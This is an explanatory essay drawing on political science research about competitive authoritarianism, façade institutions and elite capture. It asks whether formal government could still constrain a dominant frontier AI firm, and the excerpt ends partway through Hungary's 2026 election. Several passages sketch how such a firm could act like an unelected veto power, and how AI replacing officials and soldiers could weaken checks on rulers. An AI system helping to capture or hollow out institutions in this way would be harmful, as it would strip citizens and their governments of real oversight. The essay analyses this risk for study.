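# Competitive authoritarianism and formal institutions kept as a façade: could formal government still check a dominant AI firm?

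## What is competitive authoritarianism, and how does it differ from a façade?

Competitive authoritarianism is a type of political regime in which elections are a real route to power, but the people in office abuse the state to make those elections unfair. Opposition parties are legal, campaign in the open and sometimes win. Hegemonic authoritarianism looks similar from a distance, because a hegemonic regime also holds elections, but there nobody doubts the result. Its elections are a façade institution: a body that keeps its legal form but no longer changes what the dominant actor does. (The dominant actor is whoever usually gets their way, whether a person, a party or a company, and whether or not they hold office.)

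The difference matters for artificial intelligence because a frontier AI firm, a company that develops the most capable AI systems of its time, might one day get its way with a government so reliably that it had no reason to abolish it. Parliament would still sit and courts would still hear cases. How reassuring that is depends on whether those bodies remained a binding constraint, meaning that they made the firm do something it otherwise would not. Political scientists have asked much the same question about presidents and ruling parties since the Cold War ended.

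### The definition

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way coined the term "competitive authoritarianism" in their 2002 paper *The Rise of Competitive Authoritarianism* to describe regimes in which an opposition could challenge and even oust an authoritarian government. Dozens of countries had adopted multiparty elections in the 1990s without becoming democracies, and many scholars treated them as democracies in progress. One account described Zambia as "stuck in transition", and another called Albania a case of "permanent transition". Levitsky and Way thought that many of these countries were not moving in any particular direction and that their type of regime deserved its own name.

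The 2010 book *Competitive Authoritarianism* sharpened the definition. A regime qualifies if it is civilian, if formal democratic institutions exist and most people regard them as the main way to gain power, and if incumbents' abuse of the state gives them a significant advantage over their opponents. Competition in such a regime is "real but unfair", whereas in a fully authoritarian regime it isn't real and in a democracy it is fair.

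That requires a standard of democracy to measure against, and theirs has five parts:

1. free, fair and competitive elections;
2. a vote for every adult;
3. broad protection of civil liberties, including speech, press and association;
4. no unelected authority, such as an army, a monarch or a clergy, that limits elected officials' power to govern;
5. a reasonably level playing field between government and opposition.

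The first four were already common ground among scholars who followed the American theorist Robert Dahl. Levitsky and Way added the fifth and listed it separately for two reasons. First, a party without money or airtime suffers much of the damage between elections, so assessments of whether the vote was free and fair tend to miss it. Second, some of the worst tilting violates nobody's civil liberties. For example, a government that would violate them by closing a newspaper can instead arrange for a friendly businessman to control it.

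Levitsky and Way use only three of the five in their rule for classifying a regime. A country counts as competitive authoritarian when incumbents abuse the state in ways that violate free elections, civil liberties or the level playing field. A country also falls short of democracy if it denies the vote to a large share of its adults or if generals overrule ministers, but Levitsky and Way give those conditions other names. Leaving unelected authorities out of the rule matters a great deal when the dominant actor is a company.

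### Where opponents can still win something

Opponents can contest power in four arenas: elections, the legislature, the courts and the media.

Most serious challenges come through elections. Daniel arap Moi, Kenya's president, said that politics, unlike football, did not deserve a level playing field: "Here, you try that and you will be roasted." His party still lost the 2002 election. Raila Odinga, an opposition leader, had allied his party with Moi in exchange for police protection and patronage. The party joined the cabinet in 2001, and a year later Odinga led a mass defection that helped defeat the government.

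Challenges from a legislature are rarer. In Belarus in 1996, President Lukashenka's opponents in parliament began impeachment proceedings against him, which ended only when the constitutional court stopped them.

Courts sometimes rule against the government too. Peru's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 1997 against President Alberto Fujimori's bid for a third term, and Zimbabwe's Supreme Court ruled in 2000 against Robert Mugabe's land-reform programme. But by 2000 Fujimori controlled enough of the judicial and electoral authorities to get his third term declared legal.

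By 1997, Croatia's independent newspapers had faced more than 230 government-sponsored libel suits. The suits were harassment, but they also suggest that the papers were printing things the government objected to, which a façade press would not do.

These challenges are dangerous to a ruler because they are legal and because people at home and abroad mostly see them as legitimate. To stop one, he may have to openly steal an election or close a parliament, and then face isolation abroad and conflict at home, but if he lets it proceed, he may lose power. Levitsky and Way trace several crises to this dilemma, including those in Russia in 1993, Malaysia in 1998–1999, Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004. The Belarusian case also shows how much the arenas depend on one another, since a court friendly to the ruler can undo what a hostile parliament starts.

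### The uneven playing field

Every government has some advantage over its opposition, so Levitsky and Way call the playing field uneven only when incumbents widely abuse state institutions for partisan ends, and this abuse systematically favours them over the opposition and seriously handicaps the opposition's ability to organise and compete. They look at access to resources, media and the law.

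Ruling parties in these regimes have far outspent their opponents. In Mexico's 1994 election, the ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) admitted to spending 13 times as much as the two main opposition parties combined, and some observers put the ratio at 20 to 1. Boris Yeltsin's 1996 campaign in Russia spent between 30 and 150 times the amount permitted the opposition. Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, owned businesses worth $4.5 billion and outspent its opponents by more than 50 to 1. Governments also deter people from funding the opposition. In Cambodia, the government told businesspeople that financing the opposition Sam Rainsy Party meant "committing economic suicide".

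The simplest way for a government to control the media is to own it. Subtler governments leave the stations in private hands and influence them in other ways. Under President Leonid Kuchma in Ukraine, the head of the presidential administration owned a popular television channel and sent all the major stations orders, known as *temnyki*, on how to cover events. In Peru, the intelligence service paid private stations to cooperate.

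A government can use the law against its opponents if it controls the courts. Malaysia's packed judiciary settled a split in the ruling party in Prime Minister Mahathir's favour in 1988, and a decade later it allowed him to imprison his main rival on dubious charges. A government can also enforce the law selectively, which is hard to object to because each prosecution may be technically correct. In 2003 the Russian oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky started giving money to opposition groups, and Vladimir Putin's government responded by imprisoning him for tax offences and seizing his company's property.

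When the playing field is uneven enough, a ruler may not need fraud or open repression. Way and Levitsky (2010), in *Why Democracy Needs a Level Playing Field*, describe how parties without resources weaken, collapse or join the government, which shrinks the opposition without damaging the ruler's reputation abroad. But ruling parties with these advantages can still lose. The PRI and the Kuomintang both lost the presidency in 2000, even though the Kuomintang had outspent its rivals on a scale no established democracy had seen. Even an enormous gap in money is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that an institution has become a façade.

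### The line between a tilted institution and a façade

Levitsky and Way call a regime fully authoritarian when the opposition has no viable legal way to contest executive power. Such regimes are either closed or hegemonic. Closed regimes, such as China and Saudi Arabia, have no democratic institutions at the national level. Hegemonic regimes, such as Egypt, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan after the Cold War, have these institutions, but their rulers have reduced them to a façade. Levitsky and Way take this distinction from the political scientist Andreas Schedler, who called hegemonic elections "little more than a theatrical setting". Incumbents in a competitive authoritarian regime constantly break democratic rules but have not managed to make them meaningless.

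An election is hegemonic rather than competitive if the government regularly excludes major candidates, if repression or legal controls stop opposition parties from campaigning in public, or if fraud is so massive that the official result bears no visible relation to how people voted. Azerbaijan's government kept every major opposition candidate out of the 1993 election, and Heydar Aliyev won with 99 percent. In Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004, fraud accounted for about 10 percent of the vote, which was enough to change a result but not enough to make voting meaningless. Singapore and Malaysia are both close to the line between the two categories, but on opposite sides. Levitsky and Way scored Singapore as fully authoritarian because legal and institutional obstacles prevented the opposition from contesting most seats, and Malaysia as competitive because its opposition operated legally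 and contested nearly all seats.

Their practical test is whether incumbents think they could lose an upcoming election. Officials in a fully authoritarian regime can "rest easy on the eve of elections", since neither they nor the opposition expects anything but a government victory. In a competitive authoritarian regime, incumbents are "forced to sweat". Because the test is about expectations, a regime can count as competitive authoritarian even if the government wins every election.

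The distinction is harder to apply than it sounds. Levitsky and Way list Botswana as a competitive authoritarian regime. Its voting and counting were reasonably clean, but its opposition had never won a national election when they wrote. They say that incumbents who are popular or have very weak opponents can sometimes keep power without much trouble or cheating. So when a government is calm, its institutions may be a façade, or it may just be popular. To tell which, we would need to know what would happen if voters turned on it.

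Everyday language blurs the difference between competitive authoritarianism and a façade. *Tracking Tyranny in an Age of Democratic Backsliding* (El-Hage, Jamal and Piaggio, 2026) describes leaders who "hollow out democratic institutions while preserving the veneer of democracy", which sounds like a façade. But it also describes elections tilted just enough to make a change of government unlikely, which means an incumbent can still worry about losing. The classification it uses, the *Tyranny Tracker* (2026) from the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, does separate "hybrid" from "fully" authoritarian regimes. It puts 6.1 billion people, 75 percent of the world's population, under one or the other in 2025, including 3.1 billion under hybrid regimes. According to NPR's *Is the U.S. slipping into 'Competitive Authoritarianism?'* (2026), some experts now apply Levitsky and Way's term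 "competitive authoritarianism" to the United States, a use its inventors never imagined.

### Power from outside the election

In every case so far, the people tilting the playing field hold office and want to keep it. A company holds no office, so its closest parallels in this literature are the unelected armies, monarchs and clergy that limit what elected officials can do. Political scientists call such systems tutelary regimes, and Levitsky and Way's examples include Iran, Pakistan, Guatemala and Nepal in the 1990s.

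Myanmar is a clear later case. The constitution that its army introduced in 2008 gave the armed forces a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block any constitutional amendment. The opposition won the 2015 election by a landslide and took office, but it governed within limits set by the army rather than by voters.

Levitsky and Way left such countries out of their study, on the ground that powerful actors outside the electoral process create a different set of dynamics. The two types fail in different places:

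| Regime | Can the opposition win the election? | Would winning give it control of policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Yes, on roughly equal terms | Yes |
| Competitive authoritarian | Yes, against heavy odds | Mostly |
| Hegemonic authoritarian | No | The question does not arise |
| Tutelary | Often | Only where the unelected power permits |

Schmitter and Karl (1991) described the tutelary problem earlier, in *What Democracy Is. . . and Is Not*. They added a condition to Dahl's minimal list: elected officials must be able to use their constitutional powers without "overriding (albeit informal) opposition from unelected officials". The word "informal" covers a veto that appears in no statute. But the unelected officials they had in mind were military officers, entrenched civil servants and state managers, all of whom work for the state.

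The German political scientist Wolfgang Merkel went further in *Embedded and Defective Democracies* (2004), treating the "effective power to govern" as one of five components of a working democracy, alongside elections, political rights, civil rights and the division of powers. When "veto powers" remove certain areas of policy from the control of elected representatives, he calls the result a domain democracy. His list of possible veto powers includes the military, guerrillas, entrepreneurs, landlords and multinational corporations. The concept therefore covers companies, but the veto powers he describes are mainly armies in Latin America and southeast Asia, and he found domain democracies becoming less common.

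Merkel also explains why an unelected body with real authority need not be a veto power. An independent central bank makes decisions that elected politicians do not control, but politicians delegated that authority and could withdraw it without the bank being able to prevent them. A veto power takes its authority without such delegation. The same distinction applies to a firm. A ministry that buys AI services has delegated some of its work, which is ordinary as long as it could cancel the contract without the company being able to stop it. If the ministry could not cancel, or did not dare to, the firm would be closer to a veto power, like a general whom elected politicians cannot overrule, than to a contractor.

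A firm that directed elected officials would resemble a tutelary power more than an abusive incumbent, because it is not on the ballot. It would not need to stop the opposition from winning if the opposition would also defer to it. Incumbents might fear losing a very close election that posed no threat to the firm. A country would therefore pass the eve-of-election test, applied only to the government, even if that government had stopped deciding the things that mattered to the firm.

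The likeness is limited because an army has weapons and often a clause in the constitution, while a company normally has neither and depends on contracts, permits and property rights that the state enforces. The categories can also overlap in practice. A firm that funded one party and denied money to the rest would be tilting the playing field too.

### What became of the 35 regimes

Levitsky and Way followed all 35 regimes that were or became competitive authoritarian between 1990 and 1995. By 2008, 15 had democratised, including Mexico, Taiwan, Ghana and Serbia. Another 10 were what they call unstable: the authoritarian government fell at least once, but its successors inherited the same unfair advantages over their opponents and used them. In the last 10, the incumbents or their chosen successors stayed in power throughout. Competitive authoritarianism lasted 15 years or more in 19 of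 the 35 cases, although the political scientist Samuel Huntington had written of liberalised authoritarianism that "the halfway house does not stand".

Levitsky and Way (2020), in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, counted the 35 regimes again at the end of 2019. Fifteen were democracies, the same number as before, but Albania, Armenia, Georgia, Malaysia and Moldova had replaced Benin, Macedonia, Mali, Nicaragua and Serbia. Armenia and Malaysia had both been in the stable authoritarian group eleven years earlier. Of the other 20 regimes, 10 had remained competitive authoritarian throughout, six had democratised and then relapsed, and four (Belarus, Cambodia, Cameroon and Russia) had become fully authoritarian. Nicaragua, one of the six that relapsed, had also become fully authoritarian, so the 2019 totals were 15 democracies, 15 competitive authoritarian regimes and five full autocracies.

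Five of the 35 regimes decayed into full authoritarianism over a quarter of a century, which is a low rate. Cambodia is an example of how it can happen. International pressure forced Hun Sen's government to legalise opposition and allow competitive elections in the 1990s. When Western pressure eased and Chinese support arrived, he banned the main opposition party and jailed or exiled its leaders.

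Levitsky and Way explain the different paths first by ties with the West through trade, aid, travel, diplomacy and the flow of people and information. Where these ties were dense, as in eastern Europe and the Americas, abuse had serious consequences for governments, and no authoritarian government in that group survived through 2008. Where ties were thin, the strength of the ruling party and the state mattered most. Well-organised incumbents held on, as in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, while poorly organised ones were prone to fall, especially where the country was vulnerable to Western pressure. Their successors were usually authoritarian too. Levitsky and Way acknowledge that Benin, Ghana and Ukraine democratised although the theory predicted they would not.

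Levitsky and Way concede that the first half of this explanation has become less convincing. By 2019 Western governments were less able and less willing to punish abuse, and competitive authoritarianism had appeared in well-connected countries such as Honduras and Hungary. Yet few rulers abandoned competition altogether. Levitsky and Way attribute this partly to the continuing appeal of multiparty elections and partly to "pluralism by default", meaning that many autocrats lack the organisation and coercive force to eliminate their opponents. In Madagascar in 2002, for example, the president fell because the army would not repress protests over a stolen election.

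In many of these countries, elections stayed competitive because the ruler was too weak to end them. Formal institutions that survive for that reason may offer little protection against a more powerful newcomer.

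## Why do rulers keep institutions, and when do those institutions bind them?

Some rulers put up with elections because they are too weak to end them, while others keep a parliament they could close at any time. Between 1946 and 2008, autocracies had a legislature 85 percent of the time and a ruling party 87 percent of the time, and 93 percent of them had a constitution, according to figures in the political scientist Anne Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020).

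Scholars used to dismiss these institutions as shams. In the introduction to *Political Institutions under Dictatorship*, Jennifer Gandhi (2008) quotes a report on communist regimes by USAID, the American foreign-aid agency: "Elections were a sham. Parliaments had no real power." On this view, a dictator keeps a parliament so he can point to it when someone asks whether his country is a democracy.

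A façade parliament is enough for that purpose. But rulers also want things from institutions that a façade can't provide, and to get them they have to accept a court or parliament that sometimes overrules them.

### What a ruler gets from them

Institutions that rulers keep for legitimacy need the least real power. Under Ahmed Sékou Touré, Guinea's first president, the country held presidential elections in 1961, 1968, 1974 and 1982, and its National Assembly met twice a year. But there was only one party, and the assembly's only formal job was to endorse the laws and budgets he sent it. Touré used the party mainly to promote his own ideology, and Meng concludes that he used these institutions to increase his power.

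Rulers also keep institutions for foreign audiences. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) found that authoritarian regimes had a legislature 78 percent of the time during the Cold War and 92 percent afterward, when Western pressure of the kind that brought competitive elections to Cambodia was strongest. The timing suggests that rulers cared how they looked abroad, although much else changed when the Cold War ended.

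A ruler can also use a parliament to learn what people are angry about before they protest, but only if delegates dare to complain. Edmund Malesky and Paul Schuler (2010) studied the questions that delegates in Vietnam's single-party National Assembly put to ministers, and found that some were critical. The most active delegates worked full time, owed their nomination to their province, and had won their seats in more competitive districts. The leadership probably learned the most from these delegates, who were also the ones it had the least control over.

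The ruler's own colleagues are more dangerous to him than crowds are. Milan Svolik calculated in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that coups by insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally after the Second World War. One way to keep potential rivals loyal is to give them a share of power. Gandhi examined every non-democratic state from 1946 to 2002 and found that rulers use legislatures and parties to organise concessions to people who might otherwise oppose them, and that these concessions affect policy.

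A promised share is worth little if the ruler can take it back. Beatriz Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that legislatures and courts can't solve this by themselves, because they respond to whoever appoints their members. A ruler does better to hand the power to fill government posts to a party. Mexico's ruling party did something like this for about 70 years. Each president served one six-year term, chose his successor and left. This gave ambitious politicians a reason to wait their turn instead of plotting, but only because presidents actually left.

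Rulers may also keep institutions to show potential plotters how much support the regime has. Joan Timoneda (2020), in *Institutions as Signals*, argues that a dictator in trouble first brings more people into his coalition and then creates a visible institution to advertise their support. This makes a coup less likely to start and less likely to succeed. The institution may have little power of its own, but the dictator must actually have the support it advertises.

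Investors are in much the same position as a dictator's colleagues, because someone who could take their property is promising not to. In seventeenth-century England, the Crown made its promises about money more believable by accepting that it could not change policy without parliament's approval. In *Accessing the State*, an earlier paper on executive constraints, Meng recounts this case from the work of Douglass North and Barry Weingast and asks why the Crown didn't take the power back. Part of the answer, drawn from the political scientist Gary Cox, is that parliament also gained more control over how the state spent its taxes, so a king who ignored parliament would have had to do without the money it controlled.

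Joseph Wright (2008) tested the general point across dictatorships. He expected legislatures to constrain the ruler in regimes run by a party or the military, but to do little to constrain monarchs and personal dictators. Economic growth was higher with a legislature in party and military regimes, and lower with one in monarchies and personal dictatorships. That is roughly what we would expect if investors cared whether a legislature could stop the ruler from expropriating them, rather than just whether one existed.

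Gamal Abdel Nasser's government had nationalised much of Egypt's economy, and his successor, Anwar Sadat, wanted private investment back. To reassure investors, Sadat's government set up a Supreme Constitutional Court in 1979 with unusual independence, as Tamir Moustafa describes in *Rule by Law* (2008), a volume on courts in authoritarian regimes that he edited with Tom Ginsburg. The court ruled for owners whose property the state had seized. It also struck down election laws, which forced the government to dissolve parliament in 1987 and 1990. A court that always sided with the government would have caused it less trouble, but would not have reassured investors.

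The same court was useful for unpopular decisions. Egypt's government wanted to dismantle parts of Nasser's socialist economy without taking the blame. When judges found the old policies unconstitutional, ministers could say they were only respecting the law. This also depends on the court's reputation, because people will blame the president if everyone knows the judges do what he wants.

The court had real power for about two decades, but only as long as the government tolerated its rulings. In 2000, the court required judges to supervise elections, and the government responded by appointing a chief justice from outside the court and packing the bench.

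### Noticing a breach and punishing it

If a ruler can dismantle any institution that he creates, it is odd that one should ever restrain him. Svolik points out, in a line that Meng quotes, that dictatorships "inherently lack an independent authority with the power to enforce agreements". Carles Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, explain how an agreement can hold anyway. Their argument goes roughly like this:

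1. A ruler promises his allies a share of power and revenue in return for their support.
2. No court stands above him, so the allies can enforce the promise only by threatening to remove him.
3. He governs in secret. When their share shrinks, they can't tell whether revenue has fallen or he is cheating them.
4. The secrecy is bad for both sides. The allies might rebel against a ruler who has kept his word, or they might leave a cheat alone until he is too strong to remove.
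5. If the allies sit on a party committee, an advisory council or a legislature that meets regularly, they can check. A ruler who keeps the bargain then faces fewer rebellions, so he has a reason to set up the body himself.

The council in this account cannot constrain the ruler by itself. It gives his allies information, which matters only if they can act on it. Boix and Svolik therefore expect such institutions to become ineffective or break down when the balance of power shifts unexpectedly and the threat of rebellion stops being credible. That might happen, for example, if a ruler found oil and could afford a guard that answered only to him.

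This is one way a binding institution can become a façade without anyone changing a rule. The same people would still attend its meetings and read its accounts. They might know exactly what the ruler was doing, but he would have no reason to care that they knew.

### When does a ruler obey?

A simplified condition helps to show how these pieces fit together. It is only an illustration, and it doesn't come from any of the works above. A ruler obeys a decision that goes against him, such as a court judgment, when

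**C < p × q × L**

C is what the ruler gives up by obeying, p is the chance that others notice if he disobeys, q is the chance that they then act against him, and L is what he loses if they do.

Suppose C = 10, p = 0.9, q = 0.4 and L = 100. The expected loss from defiance is 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 = 36, and the loss from obedience is only 10, so he obeys.

Now suppose people become less able or less willing to act, but nothing else changes, so nine out of ten breaches still come to light. Once q falls below about 0.11, the expected loss is less than 10 and he defies the court. A free press can't make up for this, because even if journalists exposed every breach (p = 1), he would still defy the court whenever q was below 0.1.

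The condition also implies that the same court can bind a ruler on some matters and not on others. With these numbers, he obeys any judgment that takes less than 36 from him and defies any that takes more. A ruler might accept losses in property cases for years and still ignore a judgment that would remove him from office. Egypt's government behaved a little like this, although it replaced the judges instead of openly defying them. A long record of obedience in small cases is therefore weak evidence that a ruler will obey in large ones.

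A ruler who expects to lose in court, and to have to obey the ruling, may never try anything the court would block. Political scientists call this kind of restraint an anticipated reaction. A court that never rules against the government may therefore be a façade, or it may be so effective that the government never tests it.

The condition leaves out a lot, most importantly that q can change. The people who might act are watching one another, and a general who expects the other generals to stay in barracks will probably stay there too. Fairly small news can therefore make q collapse or jump. Technology can also change q, for instance if AI replaced the officials and soldiers whose cooperation a ruler would otherwise need.

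### How elites can offset a democratic reform

So far the dominant actor has been a ruler whom others try to restrain. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, ask what happens when a reform takes formal power from a wealthy elite and gives it to everyone else. Formal power is authority that the law gives someone. De facto power is the actual ability to get an outcome through money, force, information or organisation, and constitutional reform does not confer it. The elite in their model need not hold office, so it resembles a company more than a dictator does.

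The model has a small elite and many citizens. In each period, both groups can spend money on de facto power, for example by bribing officials, capturing political parties or paying paramilitaries. The citizens also have a source of power that rises and falls unpredictably, because large groups only sometimes manage to organise. In a democracy, they also get a fixed bonus, η, for their formal power. Whichever group is stronger chooses the economic rules for that period and decides whether the country will be a democracy in the next.

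In equilibrium, only the elite spends money on politics. Each of a few landowners might gain a fortune from favourable rules, but any one worker would gain too little from competitive wages to justify paying for a political campaign.

When the country becomes a democracy, each member of the elite raises his spending by

**η / (φM)**

where M is the number of people in the elite and φ is how much power each unit of spending buys. To take invented numbers, suppose that democracy is worth 20 units of power to the citizens, that the elite has 10 members, and that each unit of spending buys 2 units of power. Each member then spends 1 unit more. Together they buy 10 × 1 × 2 = 20 units of power, which cancels the citizens' gain exactly.

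The result is exact because each member of the elite keeps spending until another unit would cost more than it returns. The cost of a unit and the prize for winning are the same in a democracy as in a dictatorship, so the elite stops at the same chance of winning in both. Becoming a democracy therefore doesn't change the odds that a country's economic rules favour the elite, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call invariance.

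Invariance holds only if money buys as much influence in a democracy as it did before. If it buys less, the elite's spending only partly offsets the citizens' formal advantage, and democracy helps the citizens somewhat. If that advantage is large enough, the elite may stop spending altogether, and democracy becomes permanent. But even then, the model allows a second outcome in which the elite keeps fighting and keeps its influence, so which outcome occurs may depend on what people expect.

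Making democracy stronger can even backfire. The more citizens stand to gain from democracy, the more the elite stands to lose, so the elite may spend more to keep control. Acemoglu and Robinson also consider a case in which the political regime is harder to change than economic policy. The result can be what they call captured democracy, in which elections survive but the economic rules still favour the elite. Such rules may be even more likely under democracy than under dictatorship.

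Their main historical example is the American South. After the Civil War, the United States abolished slavery and gave former slaves the vote. Yet the South kept large plantations, low wages and an uneducated workforce, and it stayed relatively poor until the mid-twentieth century. Landowners and their allies relied on their power as employers, on laws that made it hard for workers to move, and on intimidation and lynching.

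White elites in the South also took the vote back from former slaves. This complicates the example, because invariance describes an elite that gets its way while the formal reform stays in place. If those votes had been harmless, the elites would have had no reason to work so hard to suppress them. The South is good evidence that de facto power can undo a formal change, but it also suggests that the formal right mattered.

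The assumption that citizens never spend on power is also more restrictive than it looks. Acemoglu and Robinson say that if each extra unit of spending cost more than the last, and the first cost almost nothing, both citizens and the elite would always invest. Ordinary people do this through unions and mass parties, for example. In the model, competitive markets and workers who can easily leave weaken an elite's hold by reducing what it gains from controlling politics, and therefore how much it will spend on power. Acemoglu and Robinson add that reforming several institutions at once can succeed where changing only one would fail.

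### Do institutions do any work of their own?

If an institution binds a ruler only when powerful people stand behind it, those people may be doing all the restraining, and the institution may be only the place where they meet. Thomas Pepinsky (2013), in *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism*, criticised his colleagues for largely ignoring this possibility. Two established lines of theory imply that authoritarian institutions are epiphenomenal: by-products of deeper political, social and economic relations, with no independent effect.

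Mexico shows why his argument is hard to dismiss. The rule that presidents left after six years might have kept the peace among the country's elites. But according to Meng, Plutarco Elías Calles founded the ruling party in 1929 to institutionalise a way of sharing power that had already emerged from the settlement of the Mexican Revolution. Presidents may have left on time because of the rule, or because of a settlement that would have held without it.

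In a short essay the following year, Pepinsky (2014, *Authoritarianism*) argued that if institutions reflect the conflicts underneath them, the same institution, such as a legislature, "will do very different things in different regimes". From knowing that a country has a legislature, we could then infer little about whether anything restrains its ruler. We would have to study who is in conflict with whom in that country, and over what.

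Pepinsky thinks institutions are still worth studying. They are visible, so researchers can compare many countries at once, and he admits that specialists who study one country closely tend to exaggerate how unusual it is, which only comparison can correct. He objects that researchers often treat institutions either as independent causes or as a complete summary of the underlying politics, and that they rarely have a theory that predicts when institutions should matter.

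The objection has a limit, because even a council that only reflected the balance of power when it first met could change what happened afterwards. In Boix and Svolik's account, the council doesn't make the allies stronger, but it helps them use their existing strength when they should and hold back when they shouldn't. In the terms of the condition above, it raises p, the chance that someone notices a breach, and leaves q unchanged. The effect is real but modest, and it disappears if q falls to zero.

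Statistical work also offers some support for separate effects. In *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival* (2012), Joseph Wright and Abel Escribà-Folch analysed authoritarian regimes in 108 countries between 1946 and 2002. Regimes with legislatures were less likely to give way to another dictatorship, while regimes with parties were more likely to become democracies. Wright and Escribà-Folch tried to account for the possibility that a regime's prospects affect which institutions it has. These different outcomes would be a little surprising if both institutions simply reflected the ruler's strength. But a legislature and a party could each reflect a different kind of underlying conflict, in which case Pepinsky would still be right.

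### Rules that create a rival

The best answer to Pepinsky would be an institution that changes the balance of power rather than only reflecting it. Meng thinks she has found one, and she begins with two countries that looked alike.

Tanzania and Guinea both became one-party states after independence, with a ruling party, a legislature and regular elections. When Tanzania's first president, Julius Nyerere, retired in 1985, power passed swiftly to his chosen successor. The country has had four peaceful changes of leader, and the same party still governs. When Guinea's first president, Sékou Touré, died in 1984, the army seized power before anyone had settled the succession. It disbanded the party, dissolved the assembly and abolished the constitution.

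The institutions that people usually count were the same in both countries, so they can't explain the difference. Meng looks instead at the posts directly below the president. Tanzania's constitution names the vice president as successor, and presidents have rarely reshuffled the post. Guinea's constitution set out no clear procedure for succession. Touré had no prime minister or defence minister for more than half his time in office, and the defence ministers he did appoint lasted less than three years on average.

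Meng compares appointing a vice president or defence minister to handing someone a sword and pointing it at yourself. The appointee gets money, staff and contacts, and can use them to build a following. Everyone else in the regime also has an obvious replacement to rally around if the president breaks his promises, which makes it easier to act against him.

*Accessing the State* offers a model of why a ruler would do that, which I illustrate here with invented numbers. Suppose a ruler and an ally have revenue of 1 to divide this year and 1 next year. A coup would destroy a tenth of the revenue, and the winner would keep the rest from both years. The ally happens to be strong this year and has an 80 percent chance of winning, so a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44 to him.

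The ruler can pay him at most the whole of this year's revenue, 1. She will have to buy him off again next year, but by then his chance of winning a coup could be anything from 0 to 90 percent, so next year is worth on average 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 to him. Accepting her offer is therefore worth 1.405, which is less than 1.44, so he rebels. She would happily promise to pay him more next year, but he knows that she will have no reason to do so if he is weak by then.

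Now suppose she makes him defence minister, and the post guarantees him at least an 8 percent chance of winning a coup next year. His average chance rises to 49 percent, and next year becomes worth 0.441 to him. The total is 1.441, so he stays loyal. She avoids a coup now by making herself easier to remove later.

This makes sense only for a weak ruler. A strong one can buy off or ignore her allies without giving them power, so the model predicts that rulers who take office weak will create real constraints and strong ones will not. In a review of the book, Wescott (2021) lists the leaders Meng counts as strong: founding fathers of newly independent states, leaders of successful coups, and rulers with oil money. Weak leaders include those who follow a famous founder and can't live up to him.

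In Meng's data, which cover 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2010, weak leaders who created these constraints faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer than weak leaders who didn't. Rules of succession mattered most. Governments usually adopted them in a leader's first year and seldom revoked them. Term limits mattered much less, because they set when a president must leave but not who comes next. A later article, *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng 2021), found that African autocracies were more likely to change leaders peacefully if their constitution named the vice president as successor. Naming someone without a power base of his own was ineffective.

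The comparison among weak leaders bears most directly on Pepinsky's objection, since it holds the balance of power roughly constant and varies the rules. It also relies on facts that anyone can check, such as whether a constitution names a successor, and not on experts' opinions about how strong a party is. But two weak leaders can still face very different rivals, and the ones who shared power may have been those whose rivals were already willing to settle. Meng's evidence makes it likely that appointments and succession rules have an effect of their own, but it doesn't show how large that effect is.

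She also shows that the more familiar institutions, such as ruling parties, reveal little about whether a ruler is constrained. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo for about three decades, declared a one-party state and glorified the party, but it existed only to serve him. He made himself minister of defence and purged other members of the elite at will. His regime was not unusual. *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes* (Meng 2019) used data on dictatorships worldwide from 1946 to 2008 and found that most ruling parties did not survive the death or departure of their founding leader.

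Binding institutions may be uncommon because sharing power is risky for a ruler. The political scientist Jack Paine points out that giving a rival a share of power also makes the rival more dangerous. In his model, sharing power therefore doesn't always solve the problem of a ruler who can't commit to his promises. For example, a ruler has no reason to appoint a defence minister if he thinks the minister will use the army against him whatever the ruler does.

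Binding institutions also do not necessarily last. In 2020 Meng used China as an example of a highly institutionalised dictatorship, with established rules for promoting leaders and a constitution with authority over both the leader and the party. But China's legislature had already removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Egorov and Sonin (2024) describe a government that has gradually eliminated the restrictions on its paramount leader's power. This fits Meng's finding about term limits, since China's limit did not give anyone else the means to enforce it. It also fits Boix and Svolik's warning, since the rules lasted while other leaders could enforce them.

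Even institutions that bind a ruler may not protect the public. Tanzania's rules restrained its presidents for the benefit of other members of the ruling party, who could count on their turn in office. The party has won every election since Tanzania introduced multiparty elections in 1995.

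## Can a tilted or hollow institution still remove a ruler?

Tanzania's voters have never removed their ruling party, so nobody can be sure that they could. In Hungary, voters removed the ruling party, Fidesz, on 12 April 2026. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had won the previous four elections, the last three under rules that Fidesz had written. He conceded on election night.

People who knew Hungary well had doubted that Orbán could be voted out. Kim Lane Scheppele's *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022) placed the country among those with "structurally rigged elections whose outcomes are foreordained", which describes a hegemonic regime. Levitsky and Way had classed Hungary as competitive authoritarian, and the 2026 result suggests they were right. But while Orbán kept winning, the evidence fitted either label.

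### How Fidesz tilted the field

Fidesz came to power in 2010 by winning an ordinary election. Voters were angry with the previous government after a scandal and a financial crisis, and about 53 percent of them chose Fidesz. That gave it more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution on its own. It used this majority to write a new constitution and a new electoral law.

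Under the new law, 106 of parliament's 199 members represent single districts, where whoever gets the most votes wins, and 93 come from party lists. Scheppele (2026) writes in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* that some rural districts had as few as 30,000 voters and some urban ones had up to 90,000, so a vote in a village could count three times as much as a vote in Budapest. Fidesz was strongest in villages, and in 2014 it won two-thirds of the seats with about 45 percent of the vote.

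Most village mayors were loyal to Fidesz too. According to Scheppele, they bought votes and threatened to withhold state benefits from people who might desert the party. Ésik (2026) adds in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* that local party bosses had power over public-works jobs and small businesses, and that local radio broadcast government propaganda as news.

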